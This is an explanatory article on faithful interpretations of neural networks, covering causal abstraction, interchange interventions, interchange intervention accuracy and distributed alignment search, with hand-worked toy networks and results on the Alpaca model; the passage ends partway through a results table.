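# Faithful interpretations of neural networks as structure-preserving maps

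## What it means to say that a network runs an algorithm

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are good enough. The input is a list of numbers that passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by its weights, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the resulting list to the next layer. The numbers that a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and all the activations together are the network's internal state. Anyone who has the weights can read every activation and overwrite any of them during a run.

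Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to describe what such a network does as an algorithm that a person can follow. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, since the weights and activation functions account for every output. Those facts don't give anyone an understanding of the principles at work. The researchers want a description at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the algorithmic level, between the arithmetic and a record of inputs and outputs.

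An interpretation in this sense consists of an algorithm and a map from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables. It is faithful if it matches how the network computes its outputs, not just the outputs themselves. Researchers disagree about what this requires, and much of the disagreement is about the map.

### Two procedures with the same outputs

*Algorithms for Neural Networks* (Morrison, 2024) gives the toy example of a network that has learned to turn 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 4, 6, 8 and 10. The network might double the input and then add two (2x+2), or it might add one and then double (2(x+1)). Given a 3, both procedures output 8, but the first computes 6 as an intermediate value and the second computes 4.

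The algorithms 2x+2 and 2(x+1) give the same output for every input, so no test of inputs and outputs can tell them apart. Philosophers and interpretability researchers usually distinguish them by looking at the network's internal parts. On this view, the network runs 2x+2 only if some intermediate part corresponds to 2x, and it runs 2(x+1) only if some part corresponds to x+1. Morrison complains that researchers have found such parts for only a handful of tasks in a handful of networks.

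Morrison proposes using learning speed to tell which algorithm a network runs. A network that runs 2x+2 needs one adjustment to its algorithm to compute 4x+2 and two to compute 4x+4, so it should learn 4x+2 faster. A network that runs 2(x+1) should learn 4x+4 faster. Morrison trained two networks of 22 units each, which differed only in their random starting weights, on the outputs of 2x+2, and then retrained them on other mappings. One learned 4x+4 and 8x+8 faster, and the other learned 4x+2 and 8x+2 faster, so he concludes that they run different algorithms. The demonstration is very small. Morrison also accepts that, on his definition, the algorithm a network runs depends partly on its learning rule and training data, which many would find odd in a description of what the network is computing now.

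Most work on faithfulness still relies on matching parts of a network to parts of an algorithm, and the difficulty is defining when two parts correspond. Suppose a network has one intermediate unit whose activation is always 2x, and an output unit that adds two to it. Read directly, the intermediate unit holds the doubled input, and the network runs 2x+2. But if we halve the activation and add one, we can read the intermediate unit as holding x+1, which the output unit doubles, so the network runs 2(x+1). Both readings fit every value the unit can take. A criterion of faithfulness therefore has to specify what a map must preserve, and it may also have to specify which maps are allowed.

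### Causal models and interventions

Comparing a network with an algorithm requires writing both in the same form. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that computes its value from other variables. For example, the procedure 2x + 2 becomes an input X, an intermediate variable D with the rule D = 2X, and an output Y with the rule Y = D + 2. A network can be written the same way, with each activation as a variable and the weights determining its rule.

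A causal model also specifies what would happen if part of it were changed. An intervention overrides the rule for a variable, usually by fixing its value, and lets the rest of the computation run. Fixing D at 10 makes Y equal to 12, whatever the input was. In the rival procedure, which has an intermediate variable S = X + 1, fixing S at 10 makes Y equal to 20. The table of inputs and outputs does not show the effect of either intervention.

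Interventions are the main reason to expect that one can learn more about a network than its behaviour shows, but they do not remove the freedom in choosing the map. In the example above, setting the unit to 10 means D = 10 on one reading and S = 6 on the other, and both readings correctly predict an output of 12.

In a real network, researchers rarely know which activations would make sense, so they usually take a value from another run instead of choosing a number such as 10. An interchange intervention runs the computation on one input, the base, while fixing part of it to the value that part takes on another input, the source. Interpretability researchers also call this activation patching. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives an example. Researchers first run a language model on "The capital of France is" and store the activations. They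 then run it on the same prompt about Germany, and it answers "Berlin". Finally, they repeat the Germany prompt but overwrite a single component with its stored value from the France run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that component carries information that the model uses to produce its answer.

Researchers can often train a small classifier to read some property off a network's activations, but this does not show that the network uses that property. Millière and Buckner compare reading off a property this way to decoding a word from the ripples that block letters make when thrown into a pond, where the information is present but nothing in the pond acts on it.

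Interchange interventions are uninformative in very simple cases. In 2x+2, the output depends on the input only through D, so copying D from a source run also copies the source's answer. The same holds for S in 2(x+1). The method becomes informative when a computation has branches, because one can then replace one branch and leave another alone.

### When a map preserves structure

The requirement on the map is easiest to see in a system simpler than any network, such as a counter that holds a whole number n and moves to n+1 at each step. We can describe the counter by a single variable that is either "odd" or "even" and switches value at each step. If the counter starts at 7, it steps to 8, which the map takes to "even". Applying the map first gives "odd", which then switches to "even" when the simpler description takes its step. The two routes give the same result from every starting number,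 so mathematicians say that the map commutes with the step, or that the diagram of the two routes commutes.

A map that sends each state of the counter to "at least 10" or "below 10" does not commute with the counter's step. Both 5 and 9 map to "below 10", but their successors, 6 and 10, map to different values. A rule for the simpler description would have to turn "below 10" into "below 10" in one case and into "at least 10" in the other, and no rule can do both. The map describes every state correctly, but it discards information that the next step depends on. In general, a map commutes with a step exactly when any two states that share a value have successors that share a value.

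A map can commute without being a useful description. For example, a map that sends every number to the single value "a number" commutes, but we learn nothing about the counter from it.

For networks and algorithms, the condition covers interventions as well as ordinary running. Call the network L and the algorithm H. Let τ be the map from states of the network to states of the algorithm, and let ω match each intervention i on the network with an intervention on the algorithm. In the notation of Geiger and colleagues, the requirement is

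τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. The left side intervenes on the network, runs it, and maps the result. The right side finds the matching intervention on the algorithm and runs that. The definition that *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) takes over from earlier work on causality adds that every state of the algorithm must be the image of some state of the network, so that the algorithm contains no idle states. Software engineers have relied on a close relative of the condition for decades. They check programs by running them on coarse values such as "positive" or "negative", and a commuting diagram guarantees that the coarse run never contradicts the real one.

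A network can give perfect outputs and still fail the condition. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) constructs an example, a network that computes logical AND correctly for all four input pairs. It has two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and two hidden units, and it answers "true" when the hidden activations add up to more than 1.8. The obvious map lets the first hidden unit stand for the first input and the second hidden unit for the second input.

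With (false, true) as the base and (true, true) as the source, we copy the value that stands for the first input from the source into the base. In the algorithm, both values are now true, so the output should be "true". In the network, the first hidden unit changes from −0.34 to 0.60 and the second stays at 0.94. Their sum, 1.54, is under the threshold, so the network outputs "false".

The failure occurs because the weights rotate the pair of input values by 20 degrees, so each hidden unit mixes the two inputs. A map that first undoes the rotation passes the same test. The failure is therefore evidence against one interpretation of the network, but it does not settle whether the network runs the algorithm.

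### Plausible and faithful explanations

Whether a network runs an algorithm does not depend on whether that explanation sounds right. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) drew the distinction the field still uses between plausibility, which is how convincing an interpretation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. The paper's worst case is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model arrived at it.

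Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in tests of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Usefulness is also a poor test. They imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system than without it, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, even though the highlights have no connection with how the model decides.

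Jacovi and Goldberg's survey also found that many existing tests assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They report this assumption without defending it. The expressions 2x+2 and 2(x+1) always give the same output, so they are a counterexample if they count as different processes. The assumption supports a common score, fidelity, which measures how often an explanation reproduces the model's decisions. A low score is good evidence against an explanation, but a high score shows only that the outputs match and leaves the intermediate steps untested.

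Jacovi and Goldberg also think that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. An interpretation is an approximation, so it loses information and will differ from the model on some inputs. If a single counterexample were enough to reject it, nearly every interpretation would fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also treats faithfulness as graded, and calls for checks that could refute an explanation by comparing its predictions with the model's behaviour under intervention. It also cites an earlier finding that some explanation methods give the same output even after the model's weights are randomised.

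### The hierarchical equality task

Much of the work on faithfulness uses a small task that the psychologist David Premack used in 1983 to study animal reasoning. The input is two pairs of objects. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" if only one does. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. Premack suggested that the ability to judge a relation between relations might depend on language.

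Networks can learn the task. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, trained simple layered networks on it and tested them on objects that had never appeared in training. A network with one layer between input and output needed nearly 100,000 examples, while a network with two needed somewhat more than 20,000. They had added the second layer because they guessed that a network would first work out whether each pair matches and then compare the results. The faster learning fits that guess but does not show which steps the trained network takes.

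Written as a causal model, the guess is an algorithm with three gates, each of which checks whether two values are equal:

- B1 is 1 if the first two objects are the same, and 0 if they differ.
- B2 does the same for the last two objects.
- C compares B1 with B2, and the answer is "true" if they are equal.

Other algorithms give the same answers. Geiger, Wu and colleagues consider one that computes only B1 as an intermediate step and does everything else at the end, and another whose only intermediate variable holds the identity of the first object. All three solve the task perfectly, so a network's accuracy is not evidence for one over the others.

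Interchange interventions can do this because the computation has branches. Suppose the base input is (A, A, B, B) and the source input is (A, B, C, D). The three-gate algorithm outputs "true" for both. If B1 is copied from the source, it becomes 0 while B2 stays at 1, so the output changes to "false", which neither input produces by itself. If overwriting some group of activations in a network has the same effect, that is some evidence that the group plays the role of B1. Overwriting a group that only stored the network's final answer would have left the output at "true".

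With the same base, the source (C, C, D, D) distinguishes B1 from the identity of the first object. Copying B1 changes nothing, since the objects in the first pair match in both inputs. Copying the first object turns the base into (C, A, B, B), and the answer becomes "false". Distinguishing the three-gate algorithm from the one that computes only B1 also requires finding activations that behave like B2.

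### Criteria and disputes

Researchers have turned the idea of a structure-preserving map into three main criteria. The first is agreement under intervention, which requires matching interventions on the network and the algorithm to have matching effects. The theory of causal abstraction makes this criterion precise. Under the second, the resampling criterion, replacing activations with those from other inputs that the interpretation treats as equivalent must preserve the network's behaviour. The third requires the diagram to commute for each part of the computation, not just for the whole run.

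Researchers disagree about how much freedom the map should have. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* argues that if any map is allowed, almost any network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm for it, a result close to older triviality arguments in philosophy. Critics also ask whether a successful intervention reveals what the network does when left alone, or only what someone can make it do. Several interpretations that contradict one another may pass even a sound test. And if some maps have to be ruled out, researchers need a way to justify the cutoff, for instance allowing only linear maps, without assuming the answer they hoped to find.

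## Faithfulness as agreement under intervention

The most developed account of faithfulness is causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard, Christopher Potts and their colleagues have worked out for neural networks. Most of the theory is in two papers, the mathematical *Causal Abstraction* and the philosophical *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*.

In the philosophical paper, Geiger and colleagues start from a view they share with the philosopher James Woodward, that explaining why something happened means identifying what made a difference to it. A good explanation therefore lets someone work out what would have happened if things had been different, and often how to bring about another result. They treat explanations that cite an algorithm as causal explanations of this kind, in which the algorithm's variables are the things that could have been different.

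On this account, an interpretation is faithful if every question of the form "what would have happened if this variable had held another value?" has the same answer for the algorithm as for the network. Comparing outputs tests only the questions in which the input changes. Researchers can test few of the other questions in a brain or an economy, but they can measure and set every variable in a network exactly. In the mathematical paper, Geiger and colleagues conclude that claims about a network's structure should meet the strictest standards of falsification.

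### Exact transformation

The central definition comes from work on causality outside machine learning. Zhang (2024), in *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability*, traces it to a 2017 paper by Rubenstein and colleagues, who wanted to know when two causal models with different levels of detail are consistent. Their motivating example was a model in which total cholesterol affects heart disease. Experiments seemed to show that raising total cholesterol could either increase or decrease the risk.

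Total cholesterol combines two kinds, LDL and HDL, which affect the heart differently. Raising LDL by 10 and raising HDL by 10 are different interventions on a detailed model, but in a simpler model that tracks only total cholesterol, both become "raise total cholesterol by 10". No rule that computes heart disease from total cholesterol alone can give the right answer for both.

An exact transformation is a relation between two models that excludes such cases. It is the condition from the previous section,

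τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers, where τ maps states, and ω maps interventions, from the network L to the algorithm H. Feeding in an input also counts as an intervention, because it replaces the default values of the input variables. Run works out the value of every variable in a model, so the equation compares whole states, including the intermediate steps.

Both maps can be partial, so some network states and some interventions may have no counterpart. But τ must reach every state of the algorithm, and ω must reach every intervention on the algorithm in the set under study. Otherwise ω could cover only changes to the input. The equation would then hold for any algorithm with the right outputs, because τ could compute the intermediate variables from the input alone. The mathematical paper also requires ω to preserve order, which means that if one intervention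 does everything another does and more, the same must be true of their counterparts.

Exact transformation is still a very general notion. It does not determine where in the network a variable of the algorithm is, since τ may compute each variable from the entire state of the network.

### Giving each variable its own part of the network

Beckers and Halpern tightened the definition in 2019 with constructive abstraction. For each variable X of the algorithm, the researcher picks a set of network variables, Π_X. The sets cannot overlap, but they can leave out some network variables. For each set, a map π_X turns the values of its variables into a value of X.

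These choices determine τ and ω. τ applies each π_X to its own set. ω maps an intervention that overwrites Π_X with some values to the intervention that sets X to the result of applying π_X to those values. If τ and ω form an exact transformation, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network. This is much more demanding, because the algorithm has to stay correct when someone sets any of its variables, alone or in combination, by changing only the parts of the network that belong to them.

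### A network small enough to check by hand

The philosophical paper contains a hand-built network that solves the hierarchical equality task for objects that are either 0 or 1. The network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Every unit after the inputs applies ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0.

The first hidden layer computes ReLU(x1−x2), ReLU(x2−x1), ReLU(x3−x4) and ReLU(x4−x3). If the first two objects match, the first two units are both 0. If they differ, one unit is 1 and the other is 0. Let a be the sum of the first two units, which equals |x1−x2|, and let b be the sum of the last two, which equals |x3−x4|. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(a−b), ReLU(b−a), a and b. The output unit adds the first two of these, subtracts 0.99 times each of the last two, and applies ReLU again:

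Y = ReLU(|a−b| − 0.99(a+b))

An output of 0 means "true", and any positive output means "false".

The algorithm is the one with three gates, in which B1 and B2 check the two pairs and C compares the results. The first two hidden units stand for B1, which is 1 if the two units are equal and 0 otherwise. The next two stand for B2 in the same way, and Y stands for C. The second hidden layer doesn't stand for any part of the algorithm. The table works through four inputs, one for each combination of a and b.

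| Input | First hidden layer | a | b | Y | Network's answer | B1, B2 | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | true | 1, 1 | true |
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | true | 0, 0 | true |
| (1, 0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | false | 0, 1 | false |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | false | 1, 0 | false |

The two weights of 0.99 must be negative for this to work. With +0.99, the second row would give an output of 1.98, which means "false", although both pairs differ and the right answer is "true". The mathematical paper has a larger network of the same design, whose formula also subtracts these terms.

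Now take (1, 1, 0, 0) as the base and (1, 0, 0, 1) as the source. The answer for both inputs is "true". If we copy the first two hidden units from the source, the base's hidden layer changes from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0, 0). This makes a equal to 1 and leaves b at 0, so Y is 0.01 and the network's answer becomes "false". In the algorithm, copying B1 from the source sets it to 0 while B2 stays at 1, so the answer there is also "false".

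Covering every case takes only a few more experiments. Whatever the source, each pair of hidden units can only receive the values (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1), so a and b are always 0 or 1. The output depends only on a and b, and the table already lists all four combinations. The algorithm is therefore a constructive abstraction of this network. For the larger network, which works with three shapes instead of two numbers, Geiger and colleagues checked the match with code. That network has 81 possible inputs, which give 6,561 pairs of a base and a source, and 531,441 ways to choose a base and two sources.

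The same network shows how an interpretation can fail even when its variables carry the right information. The third unit of the second hidden layer always equals a, so it is 1 exactly when the first two objects differ. Suppose we let this unit stand for B1 instead. With the same base and source as before, copying it changes the second hidden layer from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1, 0). The sum at the output is −0.99, ReLU turns it into 0, and the answer stays "true", whereas the algorithm gives "false". The unit tracks the right property, but for the output to be correct, the first two units of that layer must also change when a changes.

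The philosophical paper connects this to what it means for part of a system to represent a property, adopting three conditions: the part carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform the task, and the part can misrepresent the property. The pair of units that stands for B1 meets all three. Its values show whether the first two objects match, and changing them changes the answer. The pair can also misrepresent the objects: the intervention above gives it the values for "different" when the objects in the base are the same, and the network's answer is then wrong for that base in the way one would expect.

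### Dropping, grouping and merging

Geiger and colleagues prove that the sets and maps behind any constructive abstraction amount to three simple operations. In the small network, the first operation drops the second hidden layer and connects the first hidden layer directly to the output. The second groups the four remaining hidden units into two pairs. The third merges values, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become "different".

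The result is not necessarily an abstraction. If the output had also depended on which object in the first pair was larger, merging (1, 0) with (0, 1) would have lost information that affects the output, just as merging LDL with HDL into total cholesterol does.

A variable can also distinguish more values than it should. The philosopher Stephen Yablo gives the example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked at a target because it was crimson is misleading, since the bird would have pecked at a scarlet one too. Similarly, a version of B1 with three values would give correct predictions for the small network, but it would misleadingly distinguish (1, 0) from (0, 1) when the difference doesn't affect the answer.

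### Values that real inputs produce

So far every value copied into the network has come from a run on a real input. Suppose instead that we overwrite the first hidden unit with 200 and leave the second at 0, on an input whose last two objects differ. Then a is 200 and b is 1. The first two units are unequal, so B1 is 0, and B2 is 0 as well. The algorithm's answer is "true". But in the network

Y = ReLU(199 − 0.99 × 201) = ReLU(199 − 198.99) = 0.01

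which means "false". When b is 1, the match breaks down as soon as a is greater than 199.

The network and the algorithm can also disagree when the numbers are smaller. If we set the first two hidden units to 5 each, they map to "same" because they are equal. But a is now 10. If the last two objects match, Y is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, so the network outputs "false" while the algorithm outputs "true".

Geiger and colleagues avoid both failures by defining the map only on values that real inputs produce, which is the reason for allowing partial maps. No input of zeros and ones gives the first two hidden units the values (200, 0) or (5, 5), so these values have no meaning under the interpretation and the equation does not apply to them.

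The mathematical paper turns the restriction into a procedure. The researcher chooses which units stand for which variable and decides how to read the inputs. The researcher then runs both models on the same input, and the values the units take stand for the value the variable takes. The procedure fails if two inputs give the units the same values but give the variable different ones. In the small network, for example, the first hidden unit could not stand for B1 on its own, because it is 0 both when the first two objects are (0, 0) and when they are (0, 1), but B1 is 1 in one case and 0 in the other.

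This leaves interchange interventions, including recursive ones, in which the copied value comes from a run that itself contained an interchange intervention. This restriction seems right for explaining how a network performs its task, since a hidden value of 200 never occurs while it does so. But it also limits which "what if" questions the interpretation can be relied on to answer. An interpretation can pass every test of this kind and still give wrong predictions when someone pushes an activation far outside its usual range.

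When we copied two hidden units from the source in the small network, the resulting hidden layer was (1, 0, 0, 0), which the input (1, 0, 1, 1) produces without any intervention. But in a trained network, combining values from two runs may create a state that no single input produces, even though each value occurs naturally.

### Describing the network in other coordinates

Trained networks rarely have a separate group of units for each variable. Geiger and his collaborators found no such groups in a network trained on the hierarchical equality task. They did find a match after rotating the activations of a hidden layer, so that each variable of the algorithm had its own set of directions instead of units.

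A rotation is one example of a translation, an invertible re-description of a model's variables that loses no information. The translated model's rules convert a state in the new variables back to the old ones, apply the old rules, and convert the result to the new variables. Geiger and colleagues prove that the translated model is always an exact transformation of the original, so an intervention has the same effect under both descriptions.

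An algorithm H is an abstraction-under-translation of a network L, relative to a class of allowed translations, if some translation in the class turns L into a model of which H is a constructive abstraction. The philosophical paper proposes this as the meaning of the claim that a network implements an algorithm, provided that the class is suitable. If the class contains only the translation that changes nothing, the definition reduces to constructive abstraction. The class could also contain all rotations, or every invertible function, and Geiger and colleagues don't settle which class is right.

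Their example of how much a translation can do is a circuit with two intermediate variables, D1 and D2. D1 checks whether the first two objects match. D2 computes the final answer from all four objects in a single step, and the output copies D2, so D1 has no effect on the output.

We can also describe the circuit with two new variables. Let B1 equal D1, and let B2 be 1 if D1 equals D2 and 0 otherwise. This is a translation because B1 and B2 determine D1 and D2. D1 equals D2 exactly when the last two objects match, so B2 records whether the second pair matches. The output is "true" exactly when B1 equals B2. In the new variables, the circuit is the algorithm with three gates.

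An interchange intervention confirms the match. With the base and source from the table's first two rows, copying B1 while keeping B2 changes the answer to "false", as it should. But in the original circuit, this intervention changes D2 as well as D1, and the change to D2 is what alters the output. Many people would say the circuit does not really run the three-gate algorithm. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge this intuition but are inclined to count the circuit as an implementation anyway, because we can work out from the algorithm exactly how to control it. They suggest the intuition is really about which explanations are good.

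In practice, researchers combine translation with the restriction to values that real inputs produce, a version that *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* calls input-restricted distributed abstraction. In this version, the translation must also treat each layer separately, so that it can't mix values that the network computes at different stages. The inputs and outputs must keep their ordinary meaning, with the network's most probable output as its answer, so the map can vary only between them. Neither requirement excludes the circuit with D1 and D2, because both variables come directly from the inputs and can belong to the same layer.

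### From fixing values to transforming rules

Translating between descriptions complicates interventions, because changing a variable's value in one description can require changing a rule in the other. To set B1 to 1 in the circuit above without changing how B2 works, we have to do more than fix D1 at 1, because B2 also depends on D1. We also have to give D2 a new rule that compares only the last two objects.

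Early work on causal abstraction dealt mainly with hard interventions, which fix a variable at a value. Soft interventions replace a variable's rule with another rule, and Zhang credits Massidda and colleagues with bringing them into the theory in 2023. Soft interventions don't cover this case either, because the right replacement depends on the rule already in place. If B2 is already set to 0, setting B1 to 1 must make D2 a constant 0 instead of a comparison of the last two objects.

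The 2025 version of *Causal Abstraction* therefore allows interventions that take the existing rules as input and return new ones. Geiger and colleagues call them interventionals. One of their examples fixes a single digit of a number. Setting the tens digit to 9 turns 345 into 395 and 612 into 692. The result still depends on the old rule, because the other digits remain whatever they would have been. Similarly, setting one coordinate of a rotated layer changes the activations of many units, but the other rotated coordinates keep the values the network computed.

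Without some limit, an interventional could turn a model into any other model with the same variables. Geiger and colleagues therefore consider only intervention algebras, which are sets of interventionals that behave like fixing values. Interventions on different variables must give the same result in either order, and when two interventions target the same variable, the later one must cancel the earlier one. Fixing digits satisfies both conditions. Flipping a variable between 0 and 1 violates the second, because two flips restore the original rule instead of having the same effect as one flip.

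Geiger and colleagues prove that any set built to these two rules has the same structure as fixing the values of some collection of variables. For instance, the digits of a number behave like separate variables even though the model has only one variable for the whole number. The researchers use this result to define the "features" that interpretability researchers look for in networks. A set of features is any set of variables that a translation makes available and that people can intervene on separately in this sense. The definition covers individual units, directions in a layer and larger components. It leaves open whether networks store their features linearly, which Geiger and colleagues think should be tested by experiment rather than assumed in the theory.

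### One theory for many methods

The mathematical paper claims that causal abstraction unifies most of the methods in mechanistic interpretability. It lists patching experiments, circuit analysis, concept erasure, causal scrubbing, activation steering, and methods that look for features, such as sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search (DAS).

The unification relies on a graded form of the theory because trained networks seldom match an algorithm exactly. Measuring how closely they match requires a distance between states of the algorithm, a probability distribution over interventions, and a way to summarise the results. The paper's example compares the last digit of a sum with the plain sum of the last digits. These differ by 10 in the 45 out of 100 cases that involve a carry, so the average error is 4.5 and the largest is 10. The same interpretation can therefore look quite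 different depending on whether one uses the average or the largest error.

Many methods then amount to comparing the network with a very small algorithm. LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's outputs near a given input, needs only two variables, an input and an output. It gives the same explanation for any two networks with the same behaviour, so Geiger and colleagues say that it reveals nothing meaningful about the causal structure between input and output. Mediation analysis measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a chosen group of units. If the whole effect does, the network matches a three-variable algorithm in which the input affects the output only through the middle variable.

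In an ablation, researchers disable part of a network by overwriting its activations, for example with zeros, averages or random noise. The corresponding algorithm has an input, an output and a binary variable for whether that part is disabled. Concept erasure and circuit analysis both fit this pattern. The paper also includes causal scrubbing, because that method uses its algorithm to choose replacement inputs but never intervenes on the algorithm itself. An ablation can show that a network uses a concept such as "dog", but not how, because the algorithm has no variable for the concept's values.

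Path patching changes a value only along chosen connections, which the theory describes with recursive interchange interventions. DAS supplies a translation by learning a rotation, which is always invertible. A sparse autoencoder learns one function that maps a layer's activations to a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and another that reconstructs the activations from those features. The two functions would form a translation if the reconstruction were perfect, but in practice it never is, so sparse autoencoders fit the theory only approximately.

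Zhang considers the theory incomplete, partly because it mostly formalises existing methods. That seems a fair description of the unifying claim. Almost any experiment on a network counts as a test of causal abstraction if the algorithm is small enough, so calling it one tells us little about how much it has established. But writing the algorithm down shows how the methods differ. For the hierarchical equality task, an ablation that ruins a network's performance supports a model with a switch in it, while supporting the three-gate algorithm requires setting B1 and B2 separately and getting the right answer each time.

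## How candidate maps are found and scored

Researchers can check every intervention in a hand-built network with a few units, but not in a large trained one. For trained networks, they measure how often the network and the algorithm agree, and search for the map with the highest agreement.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

The usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Let Z be the part of a network L that stands for a variable X of an algorithm H. Then

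IIA = (1/N) Σ 1[ τ(L_{Z←Z(source)}(base)) = H_{X←X(source)}(base) ]

The sum runs over N pairs of a base and a source. In the bracket, the left side is the network's output after the interchange intervention, translated by τ into the algorithm's terms, and the right side is the algorithm's output after the matching intervention. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't. When an algorithm has several variables, researchers either score each one separately, as in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), or swap the values of several at once, each from its own source.

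The AND network described earlier, whose weights rotate its two inputs by 20 degrees, is small enough to score by hand. The inputs have four possible combinations, which give 16 pairs. If the first hidden unit stands for the first input, copying that unit gives the right answer for 15 of the 16 pairs, an IIA of 94%. The only failure is the pair used earlier as the counterexample. Undoing the rotation before copying raises the IIA to 100%.

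A useless map can score 75% on this test, so a score of 94% is weaker evidence than it sounds. AND is false for most inputs, so most swaps should leave the answer unchanged. If copying some part of the network had no effect, the network would still match the algorithm on 12 of the 16 pairs. An IIA therefore means little without a baseline. It also tests less than an exact transformation requires, because it compares only the final outputs and not the intermediate variables.

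### Two variables at 45 degrees

Suppose a network computes two binary values, b1 and b2, and stores them in two neurons as

h1 = (b1 − b2)/√2
h2 = (b1 + b2)/√2

The neurons hold both b1 and b2 without loss, but rotated by 45 degrees. If the base has (b1, b2) = (1, 0) and the source has (0, 1), the neurons are at (0.71, 0.71) for the base and (−0.71, 0.71) for the source. Copying h1 from the source turns the base's state into the source's state, so b1 changes from 1 to 0 and b2 changes from 0 to 1. Copying h2 changes nothing because it has the same value in both runs, so neither neuron lets us change b1 alone.

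Copying h1 can also produce a state that no input produces. For example, with (1, 1) as the base and (0, 1) as the source, b1 becomes 0.5 and b2 becomes 1.5.

Rotating the activations before copying solves the problem. The rotated coordinates are (h1 + h2)/√2 = b1 and (h2 − h1)/√2 = b2. In the original pair, copying only the first rotated coordinate from the source gives (0, 0). Rotating back sets both neurons to 0, and the network then continues with b1 changed and b2 intact.

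If we rotate only half as far, by 22.5 degrees, copying the first coordinate changes b2 from 0 to 0.5 instead of to 1. This unwanted change shrinks smoothly as the angle approaches the right one, so we can find the angle by gradient descent, the procedure of small corrective steps that also trains the networks.

### Distributed alignment search

Geiger and colleagues built distributed alignment search (DAS) on this idea in 2023, in the paper that contains the AND network. Earlier studies had tried out groups of neurons one after another, which takes too long in large networks and misses variables that share neurons. DAS works as follows:

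1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network and the number of dimensions, k, that each variable may occupy. In a language model, also choose a position in the text.
2. Run the network on a base and a source, and record the layer's activations in both runs.
3. Rotate both sets of activations with the same matrix R.
4. Replace the k coordinates assigned to a variable in the base with those from the source.
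5. Rotate the result back and let the network finish its computation.
6. Make the corresponding swap in the algorithm, and adjust R to reduce the mismatch between the two outputs.

If the columns of a matrix V are the k chosen directions, steps 3 to 5 replace the base's activations with

h_new = h_base + V Vᵀ(h_source − h_base)

so the activations change only along those directions. The network's weights stay frozen throughout, and training changes only the rotation. Because IIA just counts matches, it can't guide small adjustments. The training therefore uses cross-entropy, which falls as the network gives more probability to the algorithm's answer. Researchers repeat the procedure for different layers and values of k and report the IIA for each.

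*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general version in which any learnable invertible function can replace the rotation. Coordinates that aren't assigned to any variable form a leftover subspace, meant for activity that doesn't matter to the algorithm. Most applications use rotations, partly because non-linear maps make it much easier to match a network to an algorithm it may not run.

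Even a rotation gives DAS some room to create agreement, because its training optimizes the same agreement that the score measures. Geiger and colleagues tested this on untrained networks that performed at chance. DAS could not raise the IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input.

### Results on hierarchical equality and Alpaca

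The first test of DAS used a three-layer network that solved the hierarchical equality task perfectly for objects it had never seen. In the network's first layer, which had 16 neurons, DAS found subspaces for B1 and B2, the variables for whether each pair matches. The IIA was 100% using 8 dimensions and 88% using one. A search over groups of whole neurons reached 60%, and the neuron-aligned map closest to the one from DAS reached 73%.

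The rival algorithm, whose intermediate variable is the identity of the first object, never scored above 55%, close to chance. The algorithm with only B1 did well, scoring up to 99% in a wider network. This is consistent with the three-gate algorithm, because the B1-only algorithm is the same algorithm with B2 left out.

These scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the data used to train the rotation, so they may be too high. In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) later repeated the experiment with separate test pairs and ten random seeds, and DAS still averaged 99.7%.

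In its original form, DAS needs a separate run for every value of k, which could mean a thousand for a single layer. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) removed the need for these separate runs with Boundless DAS, which also learns how many rotated coordinates belong to each variable. At first, the method swaps coordinates near the boundary only partially. Training gradually sharpens the boundary until the method swaps each coordinate fully or not at all.

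Wu and colleagues used this method on Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt asked the model to say yes only if an amount lay between two prices, and Alpaca did this correctly 85% of the time. They compared four algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly.

| Algorithm | Intermediate variables | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
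| Left boundary | Is the amount above the lower price? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
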